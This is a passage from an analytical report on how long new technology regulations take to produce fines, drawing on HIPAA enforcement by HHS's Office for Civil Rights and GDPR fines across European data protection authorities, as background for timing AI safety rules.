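# How new technology regulations are enforced in their first decade, and what this implies for timing AI safety rules

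## The steps from a law to a paid penalty

Technology regulation places legal duties on the people who make, sell or use a technology, and gives a public body, the regulator, the power to punish those who neglect them. Enforcement is everything the regulator does to make people comply, including advising, inspecting, answering complaints, negotiating settlements and imposing fines. In a new field, years often pass between the day the duties take effect and the first payment by a violator. The AI safety rules that legislators are now writing may face the same delay, which we can measure in older laws.

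Two of those laws have long enforcement records. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is a 1996 US law under which health insurers, health care providers and their contractors must keep patients' information private and secure. The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), enforces its privacy and security rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a 2016 European Union law on how organisations of almost every kind handle personal data. In each member state, a national regulator called the data protection authority enforces it and can fine a company up to 4% of its annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, according to noyb, an Austrian campaign group that brings privacy complaints.

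### From statute to compliance date

A legislature first passes a statute. Few statutes on technical matters spell out everything a company must do, so the legislature usually leaves the detail to a government department, which drafts a rule, takes comments and publishes a final version. For example, Congress enacted HIPAA on 21 August 1996 and let the Secretary of HHS set the standards; most organisations had to obey the Privacy Rule only from 14 April 2003 and the Security Rule from 20 April 2005, according to HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule* for 2024. The GDPR did not need this stage, because an EU regulation binds directly in every member state. Its last article, reproduced in Prighter's *Entry into force and application* (2016), is dated 27 April 2016 and makes the law apply from 25 May 2018.

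The compliance date is the day regulated parties must start obeying a law. It came six years and eight months after the statute passed for HIPAA's Privacy Rule, and 25 months after passage for the GDPR. This report counts a law's first decade from its compliance date, not from its passage.

A law's duties can take effect before anyone can punish breaches of them. The regulator also needs a penalty procedure, which sets out how it notifies the accused party, who hears the defence and how it sets the amount. The law itself may contain some of these rules. For example, Article 83 of the GDPR, *General conditions for imposing administrative fines*, requires every fine to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Until the procedure exists, the regulator can advise and investigate but cannot fine.

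### How a violation becomes a case

The regulator then has to find out that somebody has broken the rule, through complaints, inspections, mandatory self-reports, the press or insiders. OCR hears mostly from complainants, of whom there were 30,256 in 2024. It also opens compliance reviews after news stories, referrals from other agencies or a run of similar complaints, and HIPAA's Breach Notification Rule requires organisations to tell HHS when patient data leaks. A 2009 statute also requires periodic audits, which could reach organisations that nobody has complained about. OCR began none in 2024, which HHS attributes to "a lack of financial resources".

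Every channel for detecting violations misses some of them. Complaints work best where victims know who harmed them, and Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, see a reason for public enforcement where victims cannot easily tell. A patient, for example, will seldom learn that a curious hospital clerk has read their file. Inspections miss violations in places inspectors don't see. Metzenbaum (2015), in *Environmental Compliance and Enforcement Measurement*, describes how Massachusetts compared aerial photographs from different years and found that wetland had disappeared at 3,248 sites within a decade. State inspectors had worked mainly from the road and missed the many violations out of sight of it, so their case files made the wetlands seem in much better condition than they were. Staff were spending 90% of their time on permit applications and inspections,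 while 80% of the loss occurred on land without permits.

Most complaints never lead to an investigation. OCR can act on a complaint only if it concerns an organisation that HIPAA covers, describes something that would breach the rules, and arrives within 180 days of the complainant learning of the problem, though OCR may waive the time limit. In 2024 it closed 28,228 complaints, of which 17,466 were closed at intake, 9,392 with technical assistance (advice to the organisation), and 1,370 after an investigation. When OCR finds a fault, it generally first seeks corrective action, in which the organisation changes its practices and documents the change.

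OCR seeks a payment when it sees signs of wilful neglect, or when the nature and scope of the breach warrant one. It tells the organisation that it is ready to impose a fine and offers a resolution agreement instead, which is a settlement without a formal finding of violation. The organisation usually pays a fraction of the possible penalty and accepts a monitored plan to fix its faults. If the talks fail, OCR proposes a formal fine, called a civil money penalty, and the organisation has 90 days to request a hearing before the Departmental Appeals Board.

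These steps are slow. Most investigations can take multiple years, according to HHS's *Enforcement Data*. In *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU*, noyb reports waits of three years or more for decisions that should take six months, even on an illegal cookie banner, followed by several years in the administrative court. noyb fights such cases itself, so this is one side's account.

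When an investigation ends in a fine, the regulator has announced a penalty but not yet collected it. DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2026) cautions that some authorities keep their fines confidential and that companies in most jurisdictions have won appeals, which may change its totals. The company still has to pay any fine that remains after an appeal.

### A timetable for an invented rule

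Suppose that a legislature obliges operators of delivery drones to keep flight logs. The durations below are invented.

| Step | Months it takes | Months since the statute | Months since the compliance date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature passes the statute | – | 0 | – |
| The regulator writes the detailed rule | 24 | 24 | – |
| Operators prepare, up to the compliance date | 12 | 36 | 0 |
| The regulator sets up its penalty procedure | 12 | 48 | 12 |
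| A complaint brings a violation to light | 6 | 54 | 18 |
| The regulator investigates | 30 | 84 | 48 |
| Settlement talks fail and the regulator imposes a fine | 6 | 90 | 54 |
| The operator appeals and loses | 18 | 108 | 72 |
| The operator pays | 3 | 111 | 75 |

The first fine comes four and a half years after the compliance date, and payment comes more than nine years after the vote. Each step in the table can't begin until the previous one is finished, so a month's delay at any step adds a month to the total.

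In practice, the steps overlap. If a complaint arrives in the third month after the compliance date and investigators start work while lawyers are still drafting the penalty procedure, the twelve months of drafting run alongside the thirty months of investigation and add no delay. The fine then comes at month 39. The late procedure has its full effect only if investigators wait for it, or if they close early cases with advice because they have no power to do anything else.

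### Three measures

The **enforcement lag** is the time from the compliance date to the first money penalty or paid settlement under the rule. For the drone rule it was 54 months, excluding both the appeal and the three years before the compliance date. For HIPAA's Privacy Rule it was five years and three months, counting to the earliest settlement in HHS's *Resolution Agreements*, from July 2008. Because the lag depends on a single case, one small early fine can shorten it even for a regulator that hardly ever fines again.

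The **fine rate** is the share of closed cases that end in a money penalty or paid settlement. If the drone regulator has closed 400 cases, three with fines and five with paid settlements, its fine rate is 8 in 400, or 2%. The rate depends heavily on what counts as a case. OCR obtained money 22 times in 2024, nine times after complaints and thirteen times after compliance reviews. That is 0.08% of the 29,025 complaints and reviews it closed that year, but 1% of the 2,167 that it investigated or reviewed. For the GDPR, noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) gives a figure of 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023, which can't be ranked against OCR's rate unless the denominators match.

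The **collection rate** is the share of the money imposed in fines that the government has received. Suppose the drone regulator's three fines total €10 million. One operator has paid its €6 million, another is contesting €3 million in court, and the third has gone bankrupt owing €1 million. The collection rate is 60%. If the court cuts the contested fine to €1 million and the operator pays, the rate, still measured against the original €10 million, rises to 70% and stays there.

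### What a fine is worth as a threat

Economists who study enforcement start from a simple product:

expected penalty = chance of being caught and fined × size of the fine

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) treats a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction as deterring an offender, to a first approximation, as much as a certain loss of $100. Polinsky and Shavell trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and its modern form to Gary Becker in 1968. In their notation, a party breaks the rule if *g > pf*, where *g* is its gain, *p* is the probability of being fined, and *f* is the fine.

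Suppose a company with a turnover of €1 billion would save €500,000 by ignoring a GDPR duty. The maximum fine is €40 million, eighty times the saving. If one violation in 40 becomes a case, and one such case in 50 ends in a fine, the chance of a fine is 1 in 2,000. The expected penalty, even at the maximum, is then €20,000, so the company gains by breaking the law. To remove that gain by raising the fine alone, the legislature would have to set the maximum at €1 billion, the company's entire turnover. Raising the chance of a fine to 1 in 80 would have the same effect.

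The fine rate gives only the second of those two fractions. It leaves out violations that nobody detects, which makes a regulator look more threatening than it is. It also counts complaints about conduct that broke no rule, which has the opposite effect.

Delay weakens the deterrent further. A company that discounts future money at 8% a year and expects to pay in 75 months, as in the drone timetable, will value the €20,000 at about €12,400 today. Legal fees, the cost of a monitored repair plan, and bad publicity strengthen the deterrent. So does risk aversion, which makes a small chance of a huge loss more frightening than a certain loss of the same average size.

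The same theory gives a reason to fine rarely. Catching violators costs public money, whereas raising a fine costs the state little, so in Polinsky and Shavell's basic model a government does best to set the highest possible fine and a low chance of detection. This works only if violators can pay. If the harm divided by the chance of punishment exceeds a violator's wealth, no fine is large enough to deter properly. A statutory cap below the violator's wealth creates the same problem at a lower threshold.

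### What a short list of fines can mean

A regulator can act only where somebody has broken the law and the regulator has noticed, according to *Number of Enforcement Actions in the U.S. Side of the Border Region*, a set of notes on environmental cases near Mexico. A count of fines therefore depends on both how often people break the law and how often the regulator notices. Stigler had a similar objection to the US Federal Trade Commission, which could report that it had inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases on fur and textile labels in fiscal 1966, but had no criterion for whether that was a good year. Velikonja reviewed fifteen years of enforcement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and concluded that its much-quoted totals do not measure what they purport to. The OECD's *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections Toolkit* advises against judging inspectors by the number of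 violations they find, since that rewards them for low compliance.

The most reassuring explanation for a short list of penalties is that most people and businesses obey the law. Testing it requires a measure of compliance that is independent of the regulator's own cases. Aerial photographs provided such a measure for wetlands in Massachusetts. The state had too many dry cleaners, printers and photo processors to inspect individually, so it collected reports from the businesses and then audited a random sample.

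A regulator may instead have issued few penalties by choice. Under advice-first enforcement, it seeks voluntary correction before considering a penalty, as OCR generally does. The OECD recommends sanctions that start light and rise high enough to outweigh the profits of non-compliance. Evidence for this explanation would be a written policy that predates the low penalty count and a record of what happened to parties that ignored the advice. If none of them ever paid a penalty, enforcement in practice stopped at advice.

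A regulator that lacks money or legal power can leave as many cases without a fine as one that lacks the will to impose them. In Britain, the two explanations are hard to separate. Good Jobs First's *A Perilous Gap* (2024) found no money penalty in 57% of the entries in its database of British enforcement actions, and linked this to two decades of light-touch policy. But key British regulators also lost up to 72% of their funding over 2009–2019, according to Good Jobs First's *Protecting All We Care About* (2024). Changes in budgets, staff numbers or statutory powers can help separate the explanations, especially when policy stays the same. noyb applies this test to the Dutch data protection authority, whose budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant rise in fines, and infers a lack of will. That inference is a little hasty, because if a case takes three years, investigators hired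 in one year cannot show results the next.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own actions, steers its regulator away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) includes the industry's role in its definition because an industry can profit from a regulator's mistakes without having caused them. Lenient outcomes are therefore weak evidence of capture. Better evidence is a record of the industry trying to influence the regulator, through letters, meetings, drafts and lobbying, followed by a change in what the regulator does. Capture can also take the form of a shortage of resources. If companies lobbied for the budget cut that left a regulator without inspectors, its accounts will show the lack of money, but the companies' role will appear only in the lobbying records.

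## HIPAA's first ten years in the regulator's own records

Congress passed HIPAA in 1996 to help workers keep their health insurance when they changed jobs and to cut the cost of fraud and paperwork, partly through common standards for electronic records. Privacy was not the aim, but, as *The Privacy Rule* (Gray 2008) recounts, the prospect of so much medical information in one format raised fears about confidentiality. Congress therefore gave itself three years to write a privacy law and ordered HHS to write the rules if it failed. Congress did not pass a law in time, and HHS then missed its own deadline of February 2000 by ten months. The Bush administration amended the finished rule in August 2002, eight months before most organisations had to comply.

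| Event | Date | Time since the statute | Time since the Privacy Rule's compliance date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress enacts HIPAA | 21 August 1996 | – | – |
| HHS publishes the final Privacy Rule | December 2000 | 4 years 4 months | – |
| Privacy Rule binds most organisations | 14 April 2003 | 6 years 8 months | 0 |
| Security Rule binds most organisations | 20 April 2005 | 8 years 8 months | 2 years |
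| Final Enforcement Rule takes effect | 16 March 2006 | 9 years 7 months | 2 years 11 months |
| First paid settlement (Providence Health & Services) | 16 July 2008 | 11 years 11 months | 5 years 3 months |
| HITECH Act takes effect | 18 February 2009 | 12 years 6 months | 5 years 10 months |
| OCR takes over the Security Rule | 27 July 2009 | 12 years 11 months | 6 years 3 months |
| First civil money penalty (Cignet Health) | 4 February 2011 | 14 years 5 months | 7 years 10 months |

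Nearly twelve years passed between the statute and the first payment. The Providence settlement covered both the Privacy Rule and the Security Rule, and the enforcement lag for the Security Rule was shorter, at three years and three months. The first formal fine took much longer than the first settlement.

Prosecutors moved faster than OCR. In 2004, within 21 months of the compliance date, a Seattle man was sentenced to 16 months in prison for using a cancer patient's identity to obtain credit cards. But prosecutions remained rare, with about half a dozen nationwide by April 2008, by which time OCR had referred 426 complaints to the Justice Department. Some of those prosecutions seem to have grown out of fraud investigations already under way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Effectiveness of medical privacy law is questioned*.

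### Where 70,244 complaints went

HHS publishes how many complaints OCR closed each year and how it closed them. The last column below adds paid settlements and civil money penalties, by the year HHS announced them.

| Year | Closed at intake | Investigated, no violation found | Investigated, corrective action | All closures | Money outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 (from 14 April) | 1,177 | 79 | 260 | 1,516 | 0 |
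| 2004 | 3,406 | 360 | 1,033 | 4,799 | 0 |
| 2005 | 3,889 | 642 | 1,162 | 5,693 | 0 |
| 2006 | 4,128 | 897 | 1,574 | 6,599 | 0 |
| 2007 | 5,017 | 727 | 1,494 | 7,238 | 0 |
| 2008 | 5,940 | 1,180 | 2,221 | 9,341 | 1 |
| 2009 | 4,749 | 1,211 | 2,146 | 8,106 | 1 |
| 2010 | 4,951 | 1,529 | 2,709 | 9,189 | 2 |
| 2011 | 4,465 | 1,302 | 2,595 | 8,362 | 3 |
| 2012 | 5,060 | 980 | 3,361 | 9,401 | 5 |
| Total | 42,782 | 8,907 | 18,555 | 70,244 | 12 |

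(For 2012, HHS's own tables disagree by a few cases.)

In these years OCR investigated 27,462 complaints and obtained corrective action in two thirds of them. The number of investigations per year tripled between 2004 and 2012. By the end of 2007 OCR had found something to correct in 5,523 cases, and none of the organisations involved had paid any money. Corrections could be substantial. OCR's deputy director told the Los Angeles Times that health plans and hospitals had retrained staff and changed their computer systems.

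### The twelve payments

HHS lists twelve cases that ended in a financial settlement or penalty before the Privacy Rule's tenth anniversary on 14 April 2013. Its headlines give the amount for three of them (the Tennessee insurer, Alaska and the Massachusetts hospital). For the other nine, the amounts below are the widely reported figures.

| Announced | Who paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Providence Health & Services | $100,000 |
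| January 2009 | CVS Pharmacy | $2,250,000 |
| July 2010 | Rite Aid | $1,000,000 |
| December 2010 | Management Services Organization Washington | $35,000 |
| February 2011 | Cignet Health (civil money penalty) | $4,300,000 |
| February 2011 | Massachusetts General Hospital and its physicians' group | $1,000,000 |
| July 2011 | UCLA Health System | $865,500 |
| March 2012 | BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee | $1,500,000 |
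| April 2012 | Phoenix Cardiac Surgery | $100,000 |
| June 2012 | Alaska's health department | $1,700,000 |
| September 2012 | Massachusetts Eye and Ear Infirmary | $1,500,000 |
| December 2012 | Hospice of North Idaho | $50,000 |
| Total | | about $14.4 million |

Cignet alone accounts for 30% of the money. Even a notorious case took years. News broke in spring 2008 that UCLA employees had been reading the files of Britney Spears and other celebrities, and UCLA's health system settled in July 2011.

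Twelve payments in 70,244 closures is one in 5,854, or 0.017%. This is an upper bound on the fine rate for complaints, because the closures are all complaints but the payments include some from compliance reviews, such as those that follow a breach report. HHS announced the Idaho settlement, for example, as its first over a breach affecting fewer than 500 patients. If half of the twelve began outside the complaint system, the rate for complaints would be one in 11,707. The closure count also ends in December 2012, while the decade ran until April 2013 without another payment, so the true denominator is larger.

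Most complaints never had a chance of ending in a fine, since OCR closed 61% of them at intake, many because the event predated the rule. Excluding those, there was one payment per 2,289 investigations. Even among cases where OCR obtained a correction, there was only one per 1,546. The $14.4 million averages $205 per closed complaint.

### Why payments came so late

OCR's leaders described fines as a last resort. By June 2006 OCR had received 19,420 complaints, closed about 73% of them and fined nobody, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Medical privacy law nets no fines*. Winston Wilkinson, who ran the office, said its "first approach" was to work for voluntary compliance, and that this had "worked out pretty well". Hospitals, insurers and doctors praised the policy, while privacy advocates said it made the health care industry complacent. The rules also limited OCR's choice, since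 they required it to try to resolve a problem before imposing a penalty, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Gray, who handled complaints as an OCR intern in 2006, thought voluntary compliance was a decent experiment but could not work alone. In her view, OCR kept pardoning the industry, left complainants without a remedy and gave organisations little reason to obey. OCR's case counts can't settle that argument because they show corrections, not how many organisations were complying. The inspector general's audits come closer to settling it.

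How OCR treats organisations that ignore its advice is a better test of the policy, and in recent years it has fined some of them. In 2019 it closed a complaint against Gums Dental Care, a solo practice in Maryland, with advice about patients' right to their own records. The patient complained again three months later, and the dentist eventually paid $70,000. OCR likewise warned Oregon Health & Science University in September 2020, received a second complaint in January 2021, and fined the university $200,000. Before July 2008 OCR never followed advice with a fine, even though it had obtained more than 5,500 corrections and must have met some organisations that fell short again.

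Low penalty caps made fines less worth pursuing. HHS could charge $100 per violation, up to $25,000 a year for breaches of the same provision, and a long investigation would be hard to justify for that sum. But a case could involve several provisions over several years. CVS paid $2.25 million, ninety times the cap, a month before Congress raised it. The caps may explain why OCR passed over small cases, but not why it went five years without a large one.

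The lack of a final Enforcement Rule accounts for part of the wait. The rule, which set out how HHS investigates and imposes penalties, took effect 35 months after the Privacy Rule became binding, according to The HIPAA Journal's *HIPAA Enforcement Trends and Outlook*. Providence paid 28 months after that. Even if OCR could not have obtained any money without the Enforcement Rule, its absence explains at most 35 of the 63 months.

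Two parts of HHS also split enforcement at first, with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services responsible for the Security Rule and OCR for the Privacy Rule. A stolen laptop full of patient files could break both rules, and each agency would then have authority over only part of the case. OCR took over the Security Rule on 27 July 2009 (HHS, *Enforcement Highlights*, 2016), more than four years after the rule's compliance date.

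Money and staff are the hardest explanation to test for these years, since the budget evidence is mostly from later. OCR's budget was about $39 million in 2014, according to The HIPAA Journal's *$2 Million Budget Increase for OCR to Police HIPAA*, and $40 million in 2023, though prices and workload rose in between. Complaints went up by 28% from fiscal year 2017 and reports of large breaches doubled, while enforcement staff fell by 45%. In 2020 OCR had 77 investigators, some of whom worked on civil rights cases, because the office enforces 55 statutory authorities. Report on Patient Privacy (2022) describes a request for $60.2 million and 91 more staff, a 64% increase in staff that implies an existing workforce of about 142. OCR didn't get the increase, and HHS then asked for $78 million for 2024.

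This is good evidence of a shortage after about 2017. For the first decade, the closures table is the only evidence, and it is mixed. OCR was not paralysed, since it could triple its yearly investigations. But an investigation that ends in a promise of correction takes much less work than one that has to hold up at a hearing, so OCR may have had enough staff for corrections and too few for fines.

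### What the HITECH Act changed

The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009, which also introduced the audit requirement, changed most of these conditions at once. It sorted violations into four tiers by degree of blame and raised the maximum penalty for repeated violations of one provision in a year to $1.5 million, sixty times the old cap. From 23 September 2009, organisations had to report breaches of patient data. State attorneys general gained the power to sue under HIPAA, and OCR could spend the money it collected on further enforcement.

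OCR obtained two payments in the 70 months before the act took effect and ten in the 50 months from then to April 2013, a sevenfold rise in the yearly rate. It is less certain that the act caused the rise. OCR had already begun settling for money under the old law, with Providence and CVS. Cases take years, so the payments of 2010 probably concerned conduct from before the act, when the old caps applied. A new administration had also taken office in January 2009, and OCR became responsible for enforcing the Security Rule that July.

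The higher caps seem to have affected the size of payments more than their number. The best evidence is what happened after HHS lowered the caps again in 2019. It had decided that it had misread the act, and it cut the maximum in three of the four tiers, keeping $1.5 million only for wilful neglect that an organisation had not tried to correct. OCR imposed a record number of penalties in 2022, but the total it collected fell from almost $23 million in 2019 to just over $2 million in 2022. The HIPAA Journal attributes the decline to the new caps.

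That is probably too simple. The amounts in HHS's headlines for calendar year 2019 total about $15 million, so the $23 million figure looks like a total for the fiscal year that began in October 2018. That total would include the $16 million settlement with the insurer Anthem, the largest under HIPAA at that time, which OCR announced before the caps changed. After the change, OCR also obtained $6.85 million and $5.1 million from two other insurers, in September 2020 and January 2021. In autumn 2019 it began to pursue providers that withheld patients' own records. These cases are easy to prove and bring in small sums, and they made up 43 of the next 65 penalties.

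Compulsory breach reports have a stronger claim to have increased the number of payments. They bring OCR a steady supply of cases in which the organisation itself has already admitted that something went wrong. OCR now opens a compliance review for every reported breach that affects 500 or more people, and HHS's report to Congress for 2024 makes it possible to compare the two routes:

| Route in 2024 | Cases closed | Money outcomes | Share of closed cases | Money obtained |
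|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints, all | 28,228 | 9 | 0.03% | $1,180,781 |
| Complaints, investigated only | 1,370 | 9 | 0.7% | $1,180,781 |
| Compliance reviews (785 of the 797 from breach reports) | 797 | 13 | 1.6% | $8,763,831 |

Twelve of the thirteen payments from compliance reviews followed a breach report, and the other followed press coverage. Breach reports therefore led to just over half of the year's 22 payments and 79% of the money. A compliance review was about fifty times as likely as a complaint to end in a payment, but only two and a half times as likely as a complaint that OCR chose to investigate. Much of the advantage of breach reports is that OCR doesn't have to sift out thousands of hopeless ones, as it does with complaints.

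The timing of the payments fits too. HHS lists five or six payment announcements a year from 2012 to 2015, then thirteen in 2016. If cases took about five years, as many did in 2024, the breaches that organisations reported in 2010 and 2011 would have led to settlements in 2015 and 2016. Meanwhile, from 2013, OCR closed thousands of complaints a year with quick advice, and corrective actions after investigation fell from 3,470 that year to 730 in 2015. The number of payments held steady over the same period, which suggests that they no longer depended on how many complaints OCR investigated.

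The power to keep penalties gave OCR some extra money, but not a reliable income. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Fiscal Year 2019 Congressional Justification* describes a plan to supplement HIPAA enforcement with settlement money at a time of fiscal restraint. The $9.9 million from 2024 equals about a quarter of OCR's 2023 budget, while the 2022 takings equal about a twentieth. A regulator funded this way has the least to spend after the years when it collects the least. It also has a reason to prefer cases that bring in money, although OCR's many small cases over patients' records show little sign of that.

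State attorneys general have sometimes done part of OCR's work. Inmediata, a company that processes medical claims, left the data of more than 1.5 million people open on the internet. When it paid OCR $250,000 in 2024, OCR did not require a corrective action plan, because a settlement with 33 states already included one.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

The 22 payments in 2024 totalled $9,944,612. Nine were civil money penalties, compared with one in the first decade. HHS gives a starting date for 20 of the cases, and 12 of those took more than five years, including four that began in 2017. Cascade Eye and Skin Centers, which had suffered a ransomware attack (criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment), settled in June 2024 over a complaint from May 2017. In the quickest case, which took a year, a Pennsylvania hospital paid $35,581 after sending a patient's full medical record,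 including her reproductive history, to a prospective employer.

An appeal can add years even when the fine is small. In the Gums case, OCR proposed the $70,000 fine in March 2022 and the dentist requested a hearing. A judge upheld the fine in September 2023, the appeals board agreed in March 2024, and OCR issued its final decision that October. But at least six of the nine organisations that OCR formally fined in 2024 waived their right to a hearing.

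HHS counts a settlement in the year the parties sign it, even if the public learns of it the next year. Nine of the 19 payments on HHS's list for January to August 2025 are among the 22 it counts for 2024, so the list can make 2025 look busier than it was.

Announcements then slowed. McDonald Hopkins' *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions* (2026) notes a six-month gap after August 2025 in settlements over missing risk analyses, the assessments of security weaknesses that the Security Rule requires. During the gap, OCR announced two settlements of other kinds, with the Cadia nursing facilities in September and with Concentra, which paid $112,500, in December. The risk-analysis settlements it announced in February and March 2026 had been signed in June 2025, about eight months earlier, so part of the gap was a delay in announcing them.

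Even so, the pace has dropped. OCR announced at least ten settlements between February and October 2026, seven of which totalled $2.6 million. *Record Access Remains an Issue* (Fisher, 2026), a health lawyer's commentary, dates the slowdown to early 2025. The cases are still old when they settle. On 23 April 2026, HHS announced four ransomware settlements, totalling $1,165,000, over breaches that organisations had reported between May 2020 and December 2021. OSF Healthcare, which paid $552,250 in July, had reported its breach in October 2021, according to LeadingAge's *Federal Regulators Settle HIPAA Enforcement Action with OSF Healthcare* (2026).

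OCR is unlikely to get more money soon. The Trump administration has proposed cutting HHS's discretionary funding by 12.5% for fiscal year 2027, and The HIPAA Journal's *Trump Administration Proposes 12.5% Cut to HHS Budget for FY 2027* predicts no increase for OCR. Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr. to Reorganize Civil Rights Office With Religion Focus* (2026) reports that HHS announced a plan in May 2026 to split the office into three divisions, one of them for health privacy, data and cybersecurity. A separate division might protect privacy work from the office's other priorities, but creating one does not by itself add investigators.

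Patients' lawsuits sometimes produce larger settlements than OCR does. In February 2023 criminals broke into the computer systems of Lehigh Valley Health Network in Pennsylvania and published clinical photographs of patients when the hospital group did not pay quickly enough. Patients sued, and the group settled for $65 million in 2024. OCR settled with the group for $800,000 on 29 October 2026, more than three years after the breach report. Fisher (2026), in *Ransomware Fallout*, calls that settlement relatively light and wonders whether OCR thought the lawsuit had already done enough. OCR's published agreement leaves the question open.

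## GDPR fines across Europe's data protection authorities

HIPAA's privacy rules have one federal regulator, while the GDPR has more than thirty, because Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway apply it alongside the 27 EU countries, and Germany has an authority for each state as well as a federal one. These authorities all apply the same text and the same maximum fines, so the wording of the law can't explain differences in their enforcement records. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, issues guidance and settles their disputes.

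The GDPR as a whole had an enforcement lag of under four months, compared with 63 months for HIPAA's Privacy Rule. Its duties took effect in May 2018, and that September Austria's authority fined a betting shop €4,800 over a camera that filmed too much of the pavement. A likely reason for the short lag is that most of the authorities had spent years enforcing national laws under a 1995 EU directive, so they already had investigators and procedures.

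Some authorities took much longer. Slovenia's could not issue GDPR fines until parliament passed the necessary legislation in 2023, according to the EDPB (2023), though it issued fines under an older national act in the meantime. In Denmark only the courts can impose fines. Ireland, where most of the big American platforms have their European head offices, first fined one of them in December 2020, two and a half years after the compliance date. It ordered Twitter to pay €450,000 for reporting a data breach late and documenting it poorly. Its fines then grew quickly, to €225 million for WhatsApp in September 2021 and €1.2 billion for WhatsApp's owner, Meta, in May 2023. The Meta fine is still the largest under the GDPR.

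### Why the totals differ

Two law firms publish the most commonly quoted totals. CMS keeps a public database of fines, and its *Numbers and Figures* (2026) reports 2,685 fines totalling €6.11 billion up to 1 March 2026. DLA Piper reports €7.1 billion up to 10 January 2026, almost €1 billion more over a slightly shorter period. Both totals include the United Kingdom.

Most of the gap comes from the €746 million fine that Luxembourg's authority imposed on Amazon in 2021, which a court annulled in March 2026. DLA Piper published its total before the ruling and includes the fine. CMS's cut-off date also fell before the ruling, but its *Methodology & Contacts* (2026) says the firm made an exception and excluded the fine. Without the Amazon fine, DLA Piper's total would be about €6.35 billion, still about €240 million above CMS's.

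France may account for much of the remainder. DLA Piper puts French fines at €1.1 billion but warns that it can't separate GDPR fines from those under other privacy rules, such as the rules on cookies. *Eight years of GDPR* (2026), an article in the advertising trade publication PPC Land, reports a count of €888 million by the consultancy Alliance Risk, based mainly on CMS's database. But that database also includes cookie fines. CMS's *Executive Summary* (2026) discusses a €150 million French fine on the company behind the online retailer Shein for tracking visitors without valid consent.

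Both firms count fines that companies are still challenging in court, so both totals include Meta's €1.2 billion and TikTok's €530 million. The totals also don't show how much governments have received. In Ireland, companies have paid barely €20 million of about €4.5 billion in fines, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) collects its figures from the authorities, so they should be more complete. For 2025, EDPB (2026) lists 2,161 fines in thirty countries. Its text gives their total value as €1,145,760,374, but the figures in its table add up to €1,160,958,216. The difference is exactly Poland's total minus the Czech Republic's, which suggests that someone corrected the Polish row in the table but did not update the text.

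The law firms' counts leave out many of the fines in the official count. CMS added 502 fines in the year to March 2026, including those with incomplete details, less than a quarter of the number authorities reported for 2025. Alliance Risk lists 218 German fines for the whole period since 2018, but German authorities reported 499 for 2025 alone. CMS can list only what authorities publish, and some publish little. The missing fines are mostly small, so they affect the totals in euros much less. DLA Piper's €1.2 billion for the latest year is close to the Board's figure.

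The Board's figure probably includes a great deal of money that has little to do with the GDPR. In September 2025 the French authority fined Google €325 million and Shein €150 million, mainly under separate French rules on cookies and, in Google's case, on advertisements placed among users' emails. The two fines add up to €475 million, and France's total for the year is €487 million, so the French authority probably reported both. If it did, GDPR fines in 2025 were closer to €690 million, and TikTok's made up about three quarters of them.

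### A few huge fines and thousands of small ones

The ten largest fines in CMS's database total €4.21 billion. They account for 69% of the value of all the fines but less than 0.4% of their number. Meta and its subsidiaries received six of the ten, totaling €2.74 billion. Ireland's Data Protection Commission imposed nine of the ten, and the Dutch authority imposed the other, a €290 million fine on Uber.

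Ireland's Data Protection Commission had issued €4.04 billion in fines by January 2026, which is 57% of DLA Piper's €7.1 billion total and 66% of CMS's total. PPC Land quotes the 66% alongside the €7.1 billion, but the two don't match. In September 2026, it fined Google another €403 million over its use of location data (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

Spain's record is almost the reverse. CMS counts 1,048 Spanish fines, 39% of its list, and Alliance Risk's slightly later count of 1,070 is worth €137 million, about 2% of the money. One Spanish telecoms company received more than 80 of them. The Board's figures for 2025 show the same contrast between countries in a single year:

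| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
| Italy | 190 | €15.0 million | €79,000 |
| Romania | 102 | €437,000 | €4,300 |
| Slovakia | 542 | €469,000 | €865 |
| All thirty countries | 2,161 | €1,161.0 million | €537,000 |

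Average fines are misleading even within a country, because a few large fines can make up most of the total. Two fines on one telecoms company account for €45 million of the German total, and the other 497 averaged about €6,300. Apart from TikTok's, Ireland's fines for the year came to €773,000, most of it from a government department that had used facial matching on welfare claimants.

Ireland's totals are high mainly because companies chose to put their offices there. Spain's regulator issues several hundred fines a year, while Ireland's seldom fines anyone but may fine a platform hundreds of millions of euros. CMS suggests several reasons for such differences. Some authorities publish fines of a few hundred euros and others only large ones, some have more staff, and some, such as Sweden's, tend to advise and reprimand before they fine. CMS says its data can't show which reason matters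 most. The EDPB has begun to address the differences in approach, and in September it adopted guidelines on how authorities should use fines alongside their other powers.

Whether an authority publishes its fines matters for deterrence, because an unpublished fine can influence only the company that pays it. In a survey of data protection professionals by noyb, 67.4% said that a fine on their own company would push its decision makers towards compliance, and 61.5% said the same of a fine on another organisation. These are opinions, collected by a group that campaigns for more fines.

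### What 1.3% measures

The best-known figure on GDPR enforcement comes from the same analysis, noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025). Using the Board's statistics for 2018 to 2023, noyb divided the number of fines each authority issued by its number of cases, counting both complaints and investigations the authority started itself.

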